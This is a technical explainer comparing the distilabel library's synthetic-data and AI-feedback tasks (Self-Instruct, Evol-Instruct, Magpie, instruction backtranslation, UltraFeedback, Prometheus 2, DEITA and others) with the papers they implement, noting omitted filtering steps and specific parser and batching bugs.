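# Published synthetic-data and AI-feedback methods as distilabel tasks

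## What a distilabel task is and which papers the library draws on

Developers first train a large language model to continue raw text. A model with only this training, called a base model, makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning, which is further training on pairs of instructions and good responses, teaches it to answer. Many developers then train it on preference data, in which each record marks the better of two or more responses to an instruction.

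Writing all of this by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have increasingly had language models write it instead. Their methods usually start from seed data, a stock of instructions or texts from which a model generates more. A language model can also supply the verdicts, as ratings, rankings or critiques. These are called AI feedback, and the model that gives them is called the judge model.

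A common way to use preference data is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on preferred and rejected responses. For an instruction x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, training minimizes

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed copy from before training, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant that controls how far π may drift from π₀. The loss rewards the model for widening the gap between the two responses, whatever the gap consists of. If the preferred responses in a dataset are mostly longer, the model can learn to write at length.

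distilabel is an open-source Python library that packages published methods for generating and rating such data as ready-made components called tasks. It began at Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation software, which opened the code repository on 16 October 2023 according to RepositoryStats' *argilla-io / distilabel*. On the project's home page, Argilla's *Distilabel*, the company offers engineers pipelines "based on verified research papers", without explaining who verified what. In Argilla's *Paper Implementations* the stated aim is "reproducible pipelines" that bridge research and practice.

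A task named after a paper can easily copy the paper's prompt, but the paper's results may depend as much on a loop around the prompt, a filter after it, a specially trained model or a particular setting. Fidelity here means how much of that whole procedure a task contains.

### From a paper to a task

Distilabel handles data as rows, each a Python dictionary whose keys are the column names. In Argilla's *Distilabel* (2024), the announcement of version 1.0.0, the basic unit is the step, which receives a batch of rows and can add or remove columns and rows. A task is a step that calls a language model. A pipeline connects steps in a graph, so that the output of one feeds the next, and runs them in parallel. Some jobs, such as removing duplicates, require the whole dataset, so the library also has a "global" step that waits until all the rows have arrived.

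To turn a paper's technique into a task, a programmer writes a Python class that lists the input and output columns and defines two functions, `format_input` and `format_output`. `format_input` fills a prompt template with values from a row. The library then sends the prompt to the model the user has chosen, and `format_output` parses the reply.

TextGeneration, the simplest task, sends a row's instruction to the model unchanged and stores the reply, also unchanged, in a new column, `generation`. In Argilla's example, the instruction is "What's the capital of Spain?" and the reply is "The capital of Spain is Madrid." The library also keeps the raw prompt, the raw reply and the token counts (18 in and 8 out in this example), which helps with debugging.

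CLAIR, short for Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions, is a clearer example of how a task works. It makes a preference pair by revising an existing answer. In the sample row in Argilla's *CLAIR*, the `task` column contains the question "How many gaps are there between the earth and the moon?" and the `student_solution` column contains a three-paragraph answer to the effect that there are none. The template gives the model the role of a teacher who must "minimally improve a student's answer", copy whatever needs no correction and avoid any hint that the result is a revision. The model must give its reasoning first and the corrected answer second, each after a fixed label. Llama 3.1 70B replied in that format, and the parser split the reply at the labels, putting the reasoning into a column named `rational` and the new answer into `revision`.

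The row now holds a preference pair, with the teacher's revision as the preferred response and the student's answer as the rejected one. The task doesn't check whether the revision is better, and here it is hardly better. It puts the distance between the two bodies at 384,400 kilometers, then states in the next paragraph that there is no "significant separation or gap" between them.

A task's parser can misread a model's reply without raising an error. This can happen with ComplexityScorer, a task that rates a list of instructions for difficulty, in the version 1.3.2 code printed in Argilla's *Task Gallery*. Its parser matches each line of the reply to the instruction in the same position and stops when the instructions run out. If the model opens with a line like "Here are the scores:", the first instruction gets no score, each later one gets the score meant for the instruction before it,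 and the last score is dropped. Version 1.4.0 added a structured-output option to this and several other tasks, which holds the model to a fixed JSON format and should prevent most of these mistakes.

### Tasks that need no input

CLAIR and ComplexityScorer transform existing rows. A generator task has no input columns, so it can start a pipeline. One example is `BitextRetrievalGenerator`, which belongs to a group of tasks based on the paper *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models*. (An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Similar texts get similar numbers, and search engines use them.) The user chooses two languages. Unless the user also sets the other template values, the task picks them at random: the type of text (sentence, phrase or passage), the difficulty (elementary school, high school or college), one of three high similarity scores and one of three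 low ones. The parser extracts three texts from the model's reply.

This generator task's template has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible forms for a given pair of languages, so in a run of 10,000 calls each form appears more than a hundred times on average. Any further variety must come from the model's random sampling.

Only some of the tasks whose names end in "Generator" need input rows. MagpieGenerator and EvolInstructGenerator run without them, but APIGenGenerator and MathShepherdGenerator are ordinary tasks that require them.

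### The papers and their tasks

Argilla's *Tasks Gallery* lists 38 tasks. A few are general tools, like TextGeneration, but most belong to a published method. Among the best known, Self-Instruct prompts a model for new instructions, Evol-Instruct rewrites instructions into harder ones, and Magpie has a chat model write the user's side of a conversation. Distilabel's version of instruction backtranslation rates how well a response suits its instruction. UltraFeedback collects a judge model's ratings of several responses, Prometheus 2 is a model trained specifically as a judge, and DEITA selects training data by complexity, quality and diversity. The table sorts these and the lesser-known methods by how much of each one the library supplies.

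| What the library packages | Method | distilabel components | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt only | Self-Instruct | SelfInstruct | Write new instructions |
| | Instruction backtranslation | InstructionBacktranslation | Rate a response |
| | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | Rate several responses |
| | CLAIR | CLAIR | Revise an answer minimally |
| | URIAL | URIAL | Get answers from a base model |
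| A prompt with a loop | Evol-Instruct | EvolInstruct, EvolInstructGenerator | Rewrite instructions repeatedly |
| | Magpie | Magpie, MagpieGenerator | Write conversations turn by turn |
| Several tasks and steps that together rebuild a method | DEITA | EvolComplexity, EvolQuality, ComplexityScorer, QualityScorer, a filtering step | Evolve, score and select data |
| | APIGen | APIGenGenerator, APIGenExecutionChecker, APIGenSemanticChecker | Write and check function calls |
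| | Math-Shepherd | MathShepherdGenerator, MathShepherdCompleter, FormatPRM | Label each step of a solution |
| | *Improving Text Embeddings* | EmbeddingTaskGenerator and six data generators | Invent search and matching tasks, then write examples |
| A wrapper around the authors' own trained model | PairRM | PairRM | Rank responses |
| | Genstruct | Genstruct | Turn a document into an instruction and response |
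| | Prometheus 2 | PrometheusEval | Critique and rate responses |

A task that wraps a trained model is almost automatically faithful to the published method, because the model is most of the method. PairRM is a small ranking model from the LLM-Blender project. It compares two responses at a time, whereas most such models score each response alone, as LLM-Blender explains on the model's card. The distilabel task loads PairRM by default and returns a ranking. Unlike most instruction generators, Genstruct starts from a document's title and text, and it produces a question about the document with an answer. Argilla's *Genstruct* recommends Genstruct-7B, which Nous Research trained for this purpose, but notes that the prompt will work with any model. If a user chooses a different model, the task moves into the prompt-only class.

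URIAL shows a base model a few sample exchanges and then the user's instruction, so that the model continues in the same manner without instruction tuning. The example in Argilla's *URIAL* uses the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

The case for CLAIR follows from the DPO formula. If a judge model picks the better of two independent responses, the two will differ in many ways that have nothing to do with quality, and the model being trained learns from all of those differences. Minimally revising a single response leaves fewer accidental differences. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* introduces CLAIR alongside new training objectives, but distilabel covers only the data method. Argilla's *Contrastive Learning From AI Revisions (CLAIR)* states under "Replication" that the section only demonstrates the task, on ten rows.

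*APIGen* (Liu, Hoang et al., 2024) produces training data for function calling, in which a model answers a request by naming a function and its arguments. It collected 3,673 working functions in 21 categories and checked whether each generated call was correctly formatted, ran, and returned a result that fit the request. Distilabel has no separate component for the format check. Instead, the generator's prompt specifies strict JSON, which the next component, the execution checker, has to load. The execution checker calls no language model, so it is a step rather than a task. It runs each call against a user-supplied library of Python functions and approves a row only if every call succeeds.

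The safeguards on this step are rough. In the code printed in the current edition of Argilla's *Task Gallery*, the step searches a function's source for strings such as `os.system(` and refuses to run any function that contains one, returning the same "not found" message as for a missing function. A comment beside one of the rules reads "not sure why". According to Argilla's *APIGenSemanticChecker*, the semantic checker does not send failed rows to its judge model by default, which sensibly saves model calls.

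Distilabel has counterparts to APIGen's three checks. However, Argilla acknowledges in *Create Function-Calling datasets with APIGen* that the implementation leaves out the paper's library of diverse prompts and offers only illustrative examples for sampling functions. This is a substantial omission, since the paper's title describes its datasets as "diverse".

Math-Shepherd makes data for a process reward model, which scores each step of a mathematical solution and not just the final answer. Human labels for every step would be expensive, so the method checks whether a model continuing from a given step can still reach the right answer. If it can, the step was probably sound. In distilabel, MathShepherdGenerator first writes a reference ("golden") solution and then a set of candidate solutions. MathShepherdCompleter continues several times from each step of each candidate, compares the outcomes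 with the reference and marks the step + or −. FormatPRM formats the result for training. With the project tutorial's settings of five candidates and four continuations per step, a problem with four-step solutions takes up to 80 continuations.

The results depend heavily on the reference solution, so Argilla's *MathShepherdGenerator* advises using a stronger model for it. The tutorial, Argilla's *Create datasets to train a Process Reward Model using Math-Shepherd*, assigns that role to Llama 3.1 70B and the rest to the 8B version. But in the tutorial's full script, the variable named `llm_70B` loads the 8B model, so the script as printed checks the 8B model's solutions against a reference from the same model. The tutorial also draws its problems from the test portion of GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and ignores the answers that come with them. It uses only three problems,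 which does no harm, but a larger version of the pipeline uses the entire test portion, and GSM8K could no longer fairly test a reward model trained on its output. These faults are easy to fix and don't affect the tasks themselves, but many users start by copying the example.

### Releases and maintenance

In the 0.x versions of distilabel, a user could combine at most two models, a "generator" to write responses and then a "labeller" to rate them. This was enough for preference data, and Argilla published several such datasets, but DEITA needs several models and more complicated steps. Argilla gave that as a reason for rewriting the library from scratch, and released the result as version 1.0.0 on 17 April 2024.

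Most of the methods above were added to the new design. Magpie came in version 1.3.0. Version 1.4.0, which Argilla's *Releases* dates to 8 October 2024, added APIGen, CLAIR and URIAL. Math-Shepherd followed in 1.5.0, along with support for images, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of distilabel*. The notes for versions 1.5.1 to 1.5.3, the last of them from early 2025, list mainly bug fixes and no change to the prompts or procedure of any of these methods. A comparison of paper and code that holds for 1.5.0 should therefore hold for 1.5.3. Findings from 1.3.2 need more care, because 1.4.0 changed Magpie and several of the rating tasks.

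The library's original authors "have moved on to other projects", according to the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms' *distilabel* reproduces, and community members have joined to maintain the code and prepare the next release. Until then, the README directs users to the development branch for fixes. Good First Issue's *argilla-io/distilabel* lists a change to the repository on 8 December 2025, with 94 issues open, but in May 2026 the latest version in PyPI Stats' *distilabel* was still 1.5.3.

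People still install distilabel. pepy.tech recorded 10,583 downloads in 30 days, including automated ones. Over three months, version 1.5.3 accounted for 55% of downloads and version 1.4.1, which has no Math-Shepherd tasks, for 34%.

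## Methods that write instructions: the code compared with the papers

Self-Instruct, Evol-Instruct, Magpie and instruction backtranslation all produce instructions without paying people to write them. Self-Instruct starts from a small set of human-written tasks, Evol-Instruct from an existing instruction dataset, Magpie from a chat model alone, and instruction backtranslation from web pages. The distilabel tasks for Evol-Instruct and Magpie reproduce each paper's central step but leave out the filtering, while the tasks for Self-Instruct and instruction backtranslation leave out the central step.

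The release notes in Ecosyste.ms for versions after 1.3.2 mention changes to only one of these four tasks, Magpie, so the 1.3.2 code should be a good guide to the other three.

### Self-Instruct

Wang, Kordi, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, began with a pool of 175 tasks that people had written, each an instruction with one worked example. Their procedure ran in a loop:

1. Sample eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two machine-written, and have GPT-3 continue the list.
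2. Ask GPT-3 whether each new instruction is a classification task.
3. Have GPT-3 write examples. Normally it writes an input and then the output. For a classification task it picks the label first, because otherwise it tended to write inputs that all fit one label.
4. Add the new instruction to the pool unless it is too similar to one already there.

The similarity test uses ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap between two texts:

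ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Here m and n are the lengths of the texts in words, and L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Identical texts score 1. In the paper, an instruction enters the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a short poem about the sea" share six words in order, so they score 12/13, or 0.92, and the filter would reject the second as a near-copy of the first. "Compose verses on the ocean" shares only "the" with the first and scores 0.18, so a paraphrase like this can pass the filter.

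The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One author checked 200 of the instructions and found that 92% described a valid task, but the instruction, input and output were all correct in only 54% of cases. Even so, training GPT-3 on this data raised its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks by 33 percentage points.

In distilabel 1.3.2, the SelfInstruct task uses a single prompt. It contains a description of an AI application ("AI assistant" by default), a text from the row's `input` column, and instructions to write five queries that a user of the application might send about that text. Under the prompt's criteria, the queries should use varied verbs, include both questions and commands, be one or two sentences long, and each be understandable on its own. The parser splits the reply by line.

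These default criteria don't come from the paper, although Argilla attributes them to it in the documentation. The paper's prompt for new instructions has no criteria, only a short line asking for a series of tasks and then the eight examples. The defaults look much more like the prompt behind Stanford's Alpaca, a 2023 dataset whose makers adapted Self-Instruct. That prompt contains a list of requirements, including varied verbs, a mix of questions and commands, and a length of one or two sentences.

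The task has no pool or overlap filter and doesn't generate answers, so a user who wants the paper's method has to add all three. Distilabel pipelines cannot contain cycles, so a separate script has to run the pipeline repeatedly on a growing pool. TextGeneration can write the answers. MinHashDedup, added in version 1.4.0, can remove near-duplicates, though it measures overlap differently from the paper's filter. Without these additions, the task is suited instead to writing questions about a collection of documents, which provide the variety that came from the pool in the paper.

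### Evol-Instruct

Xu, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *WizardLM*, had gpt-3.5-turbo rewrite the 52,000 Alpaca instructions over four rounds, which gave about 250,000 instructions. Rewriting in depth makes an instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more reasoning steps, or complicating the input with material such as code or a table. Rewriting in breadth produces a new instruction in the same general area to widen the range of topics. For example, a rewrite in depth of "Give three tips for staying healthy" might restrict the tips to night-shift workers, and a rewrite in breadth might ask how to stop a sourdough starter from dying.

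Rewriting often fails, so the paper discards a result in any of four cases:

- ChatGPT judges that the rewrite adds nothing to the original.
- The model's response to the rewrite contains "sorry" and is shorter than 80 words, which suggests that the model could not answer.
- The response contains only punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the").
- The rewrite contains phrases copied from the rewriting prompt, such as "rewritten prompt".

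After a failure, the original instruction goes into the next round in place of the rewrite.

Early versions of distilabel attempted most of this. The version 0.5.0 source in Argilla's *evol_instruct* marks the ChatGPT check as not implemented and contains code for the other three rules, two of which are faulty. The "sorry" rule checks the rewritten instruction instead of the response to it. This catches a model that refuses to do the rewriting, but it also rejects a valid instruction to write an email saying sorry for a late delivery. The stop-word rule never fires because it compares a set with the number 0, a comparison that is never true in Python. The copied-phrase rule works, but it is case-sensitive and misses "Rewritten Prompt" without its surrounding hash signs.

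Version 0.6.0 seems to have kept the rules. Argilla's tutorial for that version, *Create an evol-instruct dataset*, uses the EvolComplexity task, a variant that belongs to DEITA. The task filters its own rewrites, and the user adds only the missing ChatGPT check, a second model call that must return "Equal" or "Not Equal". The one difference from the paper is that only successful rewrites go on to the next round, so an instruction that fails once is dropped. Argilla also tried a harder seed dataset than Alpaca and found that its instructions were "already too complex". The process yielded few new instructions, and those were poor or contained hallucinations.

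The rules were gone by 1.3.2, probably dropped in the complete rewrite for 1.0.0. In the 1.3.2 code in Argilla's task gallery, EvolInstruct picks a random rewriting prompt for each row in each round, removes everything up to the last "Prompt#:" label in the reply, and keeps the rest without checking it. If the model answers "Sorry, I can't help with that" in the first round, that sentence becomes the instruction to rewrite in the second. The class has a `seed` setting, which should make the random choices repeatable, but it never passes the value to numpy, which makes those choices.

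The simplest way to restore the paper's procedure is to set `num_evolutions` to 1 and chain four copies of the task, with a step after each that checks the rewrite and puts the original back if it fails. Storing every round and filtering at the end is easier but worse, because later rewrites will already have built on the failed one.

### EvolInstruct with answers

EvolInstruct can also answer the instructions it writes. With `generate_answers` on and `store_evolutions` off, the row should end up with one final instruction and one answer, as Argilla's documentation for 1.5.2 describes. The 1.3.2 code fails at this for any batch of two or more rows if `num_evolutions` is above 1. A batch of two rows with `num_evolutions=2` shows why:

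| Stage | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | A | B |
| After two rounds, keeping only the last | A₂ | B₂ |
| Model's answers | a | b |
| Answers in groups of two | [a, b] | no group |
| Result | b, the answer to row 2 | IndexError |

The code divides the list of answers into groups of `num_evolutions`, assuming that each row has one answer per round. That is true when the task stores every round. Here each row has a single answer, so both answers go into the first group. The code gives row 1 the last answer in that group, which belongs to the wrong instruction, and there is no second group for row 2.

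The error keeps the wrong answer out of the dataset. According to the code in Argilla's *Step Wrapper*, when an ordinary step fails, the pipeline logs a warning, fills that step's output columns with `None` for the whole batch, and continues. Both rows lose their answers and their rewritten instructions, after six model calls. A larger batch has the same problem, because there are always fewer groups than rows. The warning and the `None` values make the loss visible to anyone who reads the log or looks at the data.

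Batches of one row work correctly, and the example in the documentation has only one row, which may be why the fault has lasted. The development branch code, in a July 2026 copy of Argilla's gallery, still groups the answers the same way, and the release notes up to 1.5.3 mention no fix. EvolComplexity has the same problem because it is the same class with different prompts. Users can avoid it by leaving `generate_answers` off and connecting a TextGeneration task afterwards, or by running one round at a time.

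### EvolInstructGenerator

EvolInstructGenerator needs no existing instructions, whereas the Evol-Instruct paper always starts from them. Both Evol-Instruct classes cite h2o-wizardlm, H2O.ai's reimplementation of the paper, and the generator takes its list of English nouns from there. It draws one to four nouns at random and prompts the model for a question or request that contains at least one of them. It keeps replies between 512 and 1,024 characters long and sends the rest back for a random rewrite, repeating this until it has enough texts.

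Length thus decides when an instruction is finished. The limits correspond to roughly 85 to 170 English words, so a one-line question never qualifies, however hard it is, and an easy question can qualify if it is padded. The paper has no such rule. Users can change both limits, and need to do so if they want short instructions.

The generator's code has three further faults, all present both in Argilla's 1.3.2 gallery and in the development branch:

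- **Repeated rows.** The generator sends out its results after each round, but it miscounts how many are new. Suppose a user requests eight instructions and the first three rounds yield three, two and three. The generator sends three rows, then two, then six, and three of those six are repeats. The user gets 11 rows with eight different instructions.
- **A doubled prompt.** When the generator starts afresh after the first round, it inserts a finished prompt into the template that had produced it. The model then has to write a question containing the words "Write one question or request containing", followed by the nouns. Most models can probably guess what the user meant.
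- **Useless answers.** With `generate_answers` on, the code takes the last element of each instruction. It expects a list of texts, but each instruction is a single text, so the last element is its last character. The model receives a full stop or a question mark and has to answer that.

The third fault makes the answer option useless, but unlike the grouping error in EvolInstruct, it raises no exception, and the dataset will still have a full `answer` column. You can work around the first fault with a deduplication step and the third with a separate TextGeneration task.

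### Magpie

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, in a format called a chat template. To ask Llama 3 for the capital of Spain, a chat program sends a marker for the start of the text, a header with the role "user", the question, a marker for the end of the turn, and a header with the role "assistant". The model's answer is its continuation of this text.

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) cuts this text off after the first header, where a user's message would begin. Because the model has been instruction-tuned on many conversations in this format, the most likely continuation is something a user would ask, so the model writes a question and then the marker that ends the turn. Sending that question back in the normal way produces the answer. The method needs no seed data, but every call begins with the same few tokens, so all the variety comes from random sampling.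 A model set to always choose the most likely token would write the same question every time.

With this method the researchers collected three million instruction-response pairs from the 8B version of Llama 3 and one million from the 70B version. To filter them, they used a language model to rate each instruction for quality and difficulty, a reward model (a model trained to score responses) to rate the answers, and embeddings to find instructions that were too similar to others. They kept 300,000 pairs from each collection. Base models trained on the filtered data performed about as well on some chat benchmarks as Llama 3 8B Instruct, for which Meta had used more than ten million examples.

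Distilabel's Magpie task closely reproduces the paper's generating step. It sends the model the opening of a user's turn, takes the continuation as the instruction and asks for the response. Users can also have it stop after the instruction or continue for several turns. For each further turn, the task appends another open user header to the conversation, and the model writes a follow-up question. A conversation of n turns therefore takes 2n calls. Users can steer the topic by putting a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, before the user's turn. For example, a prompt that describes a mathematics tutor will mostly produce mathematics questions. The paper also describes both multi-turn generation and steering by system prompt.

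The changes since version 1.3.2 make the task more convenient to use. According to the notes in Ecosyste.ms, version 1.4.0 let users give several system prompts with a probability for each, and fixed a bug that made the column names depend on the model's output. Version 1.5.0 added support for llama.cpp and Ollama, two programs for running models locally. This matters because the task sends half a turn, which is impossible with the many commercial services that accept only complete messages and build the template themselves.

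The task contains none of the paper's filtering, which removed 85% of the data. Users can build a comparable filtering stage from other parts of the library, such as its scoring tasks and, from 1.4.0, EmbeddingDedup, which removes texts whose embeddings are too similar. Argilla did something similar for its magpie-ultra dataset. But users have to choose the filters and thresholds themselves. Anyone who trains on the task's unfiltered output is using data closer to the paper's raw collection than to the data behind its best results.

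### Instruction backtranslation

Machine translation researchers have long used backtranslation to make training data: they take good text in the target language and have a model produce the source sentence. Li, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, applied the idea to instructions. The web is full of text that would make a good answer to some question, and only the question is missing. Their procedure has four stages:

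1. Train a language model on 3,200 human-written pairs in reverse, so that it learns to predict the instruction from the response.
2. Run this model on about 502,000 passages of web text, to write an instruction for each.
3. Train a second model on the same 3,200 pairs in the usual direction, and have it rate every new pair from 1 to 5.
4. Train on the best pairs together with the original 3,200, then have the improved model rate everything again.

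After the second rating, 41,821 pairs had the top score. The rating was essential, because when the researchers trained on the unrated pairs, adding more of them did not make the model better at following instructions.

Distilabel's InstructionBacktranslation task contains only the prompt from the third stage. In the 1.3.2 code it requires an `instruction` column and a `generation` column, so both must already exist, and the task doesn't generate instructions from responses. It has a judge model rate how well the response suits the instruction on the paper's five-point scale, and returns the score and a reason. The entry in Argilla's gallery uses the paper's full title as its description and doesn't mention the omission, though a careful reader can infer it from the list of input columns.

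The parser is also stricter than necessary. It looks for some reasoning followed by "Score:" and a digit, the order specified in the paper's prompt. If the judge puts the score first, or writes it in words, the search returns an empty list. The code checks only for a missing result, so it raises an error when it tries to read the first item of the empty list. It helps to count the missing scores before applying a threshold.

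To reproduce the method, a user has to collect and clean the web text, train the reversed model outside distilabel, discard pairs below a chosen score, train again and repeat the rating. Genstruct, which writes a question and answer from a document, can replace the first two stages with much less work, but the paper's method keeps the human-written passage as the response instead of generating one. In the paper, the model also rates data for its own training, hence "self-alignment" in the title, while most distilabel users will pick the strongest judge they can afford. A stronger judge may well give better ratings, but it makes the training data depend on a stronger model, which the paper's method was designed to avoid.

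## Methods that rate and select data: the code compared with the papers

The rating prompt from instruction backtranslation has a judge model grade one response at a time. UltraFeedback, Prometheus 2 and DEITA try to get more reliable grades. UltraFeedback shows the judge several responses side by side, Prometheus 2 uses a specially trained judge, and DEITA trains small models to imitate a large model's rankings.

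Distilabel's PrometheusEval task follows its paper closely if the user loads the trained model. The UltraFeedback task can follow its paper's rating procedure but doesn't by default. The DEITA components, as Argilla connects them in its own pipeline, do a different job than in the paper.

### UltraFeedback

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and assembled a pool of 17 models, from GPT-4 down to Alpaca-7B. Four models drawn at random responded to each instruction, and each was given a short principle to follow, such as admitting uncertainty, to make the responses differ more. The pool included large and small models from the same family, which tend to write in a similar style but differ in quality, so a model trained on the ratings is less likely to mistake a style for quality.

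GPT-4 then rated the responses from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the response is as confident as it should be) and helpfulness. The prompt for each aspect described what each score meant and included all four responses, so that GPT-4 would judge them by the same standard. GPT-4 also had to give a reason for every rating. In a separate pass, it read each response alone, wrote a critique and gave an overall score out of 10.

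The distilabel task covers only the side-by-side rating. The user chooses the judge and supplies an instruction with a list of responses, so the varied pool of models and the principles are left to the user. Each task rates one aspect. Besides the paper's four aspects, Argilla offers "overall-rating", which covers everything in a single prompt. Argilla made this the default in version 1.3.0, and it is still the default in the development documentation, Argilla's *UltraFeedback*. A run with default settings therefore makes one judge call per row instead of the four in the paper's procedure, and it uses none of the paper's aspects.

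Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of the four aspect ratings and another on the overall scores, with the same additional data. Averaged over four benchmarks, the first agreed with human preferences 71.0% of the time and the second 69.9%. Most of the difference came from one benchmark, WebGPT (65.2% against 62.0%). The researchers suggest two causes: separate aspects give a more precise assessment, and GPT-4 had given the overall scores without seeing the other responses. Distilabel's default, the overall rating, shows the judge all the responses together, so it should avoid the second problem. It is a reasonable way to save three-quarters of the calls. Users who want to follow the paper can run four copies of the task, one per aspect, and average the ratings.

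### Misread ratings

In version 1.3.2 the task's parser splits the judge's reply at blank lines and expects one rating in each piece. A piece without a rating yields an empty one. Suppose the judge gives four responses 5, 2, 4 and 3, and its rationale for the first has two paragraphs. The parser finds five pieces and returns the list 5, none, 2, 4, 3. An opening remark followed by a blank line is worse, because it shifts every rating:

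| Response | Judge's rating | After a two-paragraph first rationale | After an opening remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | none |
| 2 | 2 | none | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| (left over) | | 3 | 3 |

A user who builds a preference pair from the best and worst responses should get response 1 preferred over response 2. The two-paragraph rationale produces 1 over 3, which is still in the right order. The opening remark produces 2 over 3, so DPO would train the model to prefer response 2, the judge's last choice, to response 3, its second choice. Affected rows are easy to find because they have more ratings than responses.

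With the structured-output option, available from version 1.4.0, the ratings come in one JSON list and the rationales in another, so blank lines cause no problems. The documentation is inconsistent about whether the option is on by default. One example switches it off, while two others are described as using it but don't switch it on. Setting `use_default_structured_output` explicitly is safest.

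Valid JSON can still contain a bad rating. In one of Argilla's examples, Llama 3.1 70B rates two answers to "How much is 2+2?" for helpfulness. It gives "4" a rating of 1 and "and a car" a rating of 5, but its rationales describe the first answer as correct and the second as irrelevant. It also returns three values in the `types` list for two answers. The bad ratings may be partly due to the order of the fields, since the model writes all the ratings before any of the rationales. Earlier research cited in the Prometheus 2 paper found that judge models agree better with people when they write their feedback first. It is worth checking a sample of the ratings against their rationales before training on either.

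### Prometheus 2

*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk et al., 2024) presents an open judge model intended to replace GPT-4 and apply any criterion the user chooses. The model has two modes. In direct assessment, it receives an instruction, a response, a reference answer and a rubric, and returns written feedback and a whole-number score from 1 to 5. The rubric states a criterion and describes each score. For example, the criterion might be whether a patient without medical training could follow the response, with 1 for a text full of unexplained terms and 5 for one that explains them all. In pairwise ranking, the model receives two responses and a criterion without score descriptions, and picks the better response.

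The training data consisted of 100,000 direct assessments and 200,000 comparisons, covering 1,000 criteria. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each kind and then merged the two. In its simplest form, merging is a weighted average of the copies' parameters:

θ = α θ_direct + (1 − α) θ_pairwise

The paper used a more elaborate variant called DARE-Linear. For the 7B model, merging gave an average correlation with GPT-4's scores of 0.62, compared with 0.49 for a single model trained on both kinds of data. The two approaches were nearly equal in pairwise ranking.

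The table compares the larger Prometheus 2 model with Mixtral, the model it came from, and with GPT-4. The first column of figures gives each model's correlation with human scores on FLASK, a set of 2,000 responses. The other columns give the percentage of pairs on which the model agreed with people, excluding ties, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Judge | FLASK | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | Auto-J Eval |
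|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 0.555 | 85.5 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| Mixtral (8x7B), no judge training | 0.420 | 77.4 | 71.4 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 0.679 | 91.0 | 79.9 | 83.1 |

Training a judge clearly helped, though it gained only half a point on MT-Bench. PairRM, the much smaller ranking model that distilabel also wraps, scored 59% on both MT-Bench and Auto-J Eval. GPT-4 was still the better judge in every column, and general models have improved a lot since 2024. The main reasons to use Prometheus 2 today are cost, privacy and the ability to rerun the same fixed judge later.

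Distilabel's PrometheusEval task supports both modes. Its documentation recommends the trained Prometheus 2 models and does not guarantee the format or quality of critiques from any other. In the paper, Kim and colleagues found that models without judge training often failed to reply in the required format, so they called such models repeatedly until a score appeared. The Mixtral results in the table include those retries. A pipeline that makes one call per row with such a model would lose some ratings.

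The task also makes the reference answer optional, but the paper's FLASK correlations come from runs that included one. Without one, agreement on direct assessment is likely to be somewhat lower. The pairwise figures in the table don't depend on reference answers.

The two rating tasks also differ in how many model calls they need. To rate four responses on one criterion, UltraFeedback needs one call, while PrometheusEval needs four for direct assessment or six to compare every pair.

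### DEITA in the paper

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, started with more data than they wanted to train on. They had a pool of about 300,000 instruction-response pairs from existing datasets and looked for the 6,000 most useful. When they had ChatGPT grade examples one at a time, it gave most of them similar scores. Their method gets finer distinctions by having it compare versions of the same text:

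1. Take 2,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset and have ChatGPT rewrite each instruction five times, making it harder each time with prompts from Evol-Instruct.
2. Put all six versions in one prompt and have ChatGPT rank and score them.
3. Train a 7B LLaMA model on these scores to predict the complexity, c, of any instruction.
4. Rewrite and rank the responses in the same way, this time for helpfulness, depth and detail, and train a second 7B model to predict their quality, q.
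5. Score every pair in the pool with the two trained models and sort by the product s = c × q.
6. Go down the sorted list and select each pair unless it is too similar to one already selected, stopping at 6,000.

The last step compares embeddings from a 13B LLaMA model. A pair x joins the selected set S if

max over y in S of cos(x, y) < 0.9

where cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The paper's own formula has a "cosine distance" below 0.9. Read literally, that would admit near-copies and reject unusual examples, so the quantity must really be a similarity.

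The rewritten texts are used only to train the two scorers, not in the final dataset. Producing the training data from the 2,000 examples takes roughly 24,000 ChatGPT calls (20,000 rewrites and 4,000 rankings). Once trained, the small models can score a pool of any size without further ChatGPT calls.

A 13B LLaMA model trained on the 6,000 selected pairs scored 6.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 grades, against 5.84 for 6,000 random pairs from the same pool. Vicuna, which started from the same model and used 125,000 examples, scored 6.39 on MT-Bench but did better on AlpacaEval, another chat test (82.1% against 77.1%). With 10,000 examples, the selected data also beat random data on four multiple-choice tests, by an average of 64.3% to 60.1%. These tests have no judge, so that gain can't come from a judge sharing the preferences of ChatGPT, which guided the selection.

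### DEITA in distilabel

The library has components for most of these steps, though none of them trains a scorer. EvolComplexity and EvolQuality rewrite instructions and responses, ComplexityScorer and QualityScorer have a judge score the versions together, and DeitaFiltering selects the data.

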